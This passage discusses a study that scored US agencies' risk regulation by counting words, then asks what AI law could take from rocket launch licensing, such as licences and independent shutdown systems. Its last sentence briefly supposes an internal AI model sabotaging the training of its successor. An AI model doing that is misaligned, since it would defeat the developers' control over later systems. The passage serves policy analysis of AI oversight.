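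Counting words also produces some odd results. Regulations on hemp farming and train horns scored near the top. The Food and Drug Administration scored zero for assessing uncertainty, although two of the five experts the researchers interviewed named it as an agency that does this well. The researchers also tried to measure attention to unlikely catastrophes but discarded the data as unreliable, and two of the experts thought no agency explicitly tries to deal with such risks. Anderson-Samways and colleagues present the scores as a way to find cases worth studying, not as a ranking or an endorsement, and the scores should be used only for that purpose.

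The commercial space office is the most useful addition to the list. A company generally needs a licence to launch a large rocket, even to test it or carry its own satellites, so the rules cover a developer that is also the first user. They protect people who have nothing to do with the launch. The operator must calculate expected public casualties, which may not exceed one per 10,000 launches. Many rockets also carry a system that can destroy them or shut down their engines if they leave their planned path.

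An AI law could borrow the licence and the independent means of shutting a system down, but the casualty limit would be much harder to copy. Launch engineers can estimate casualties because they know where a rocket could come down, how it might break up and how many people live below. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for an internal model that might be stolen or might sabotage the training of its successor.
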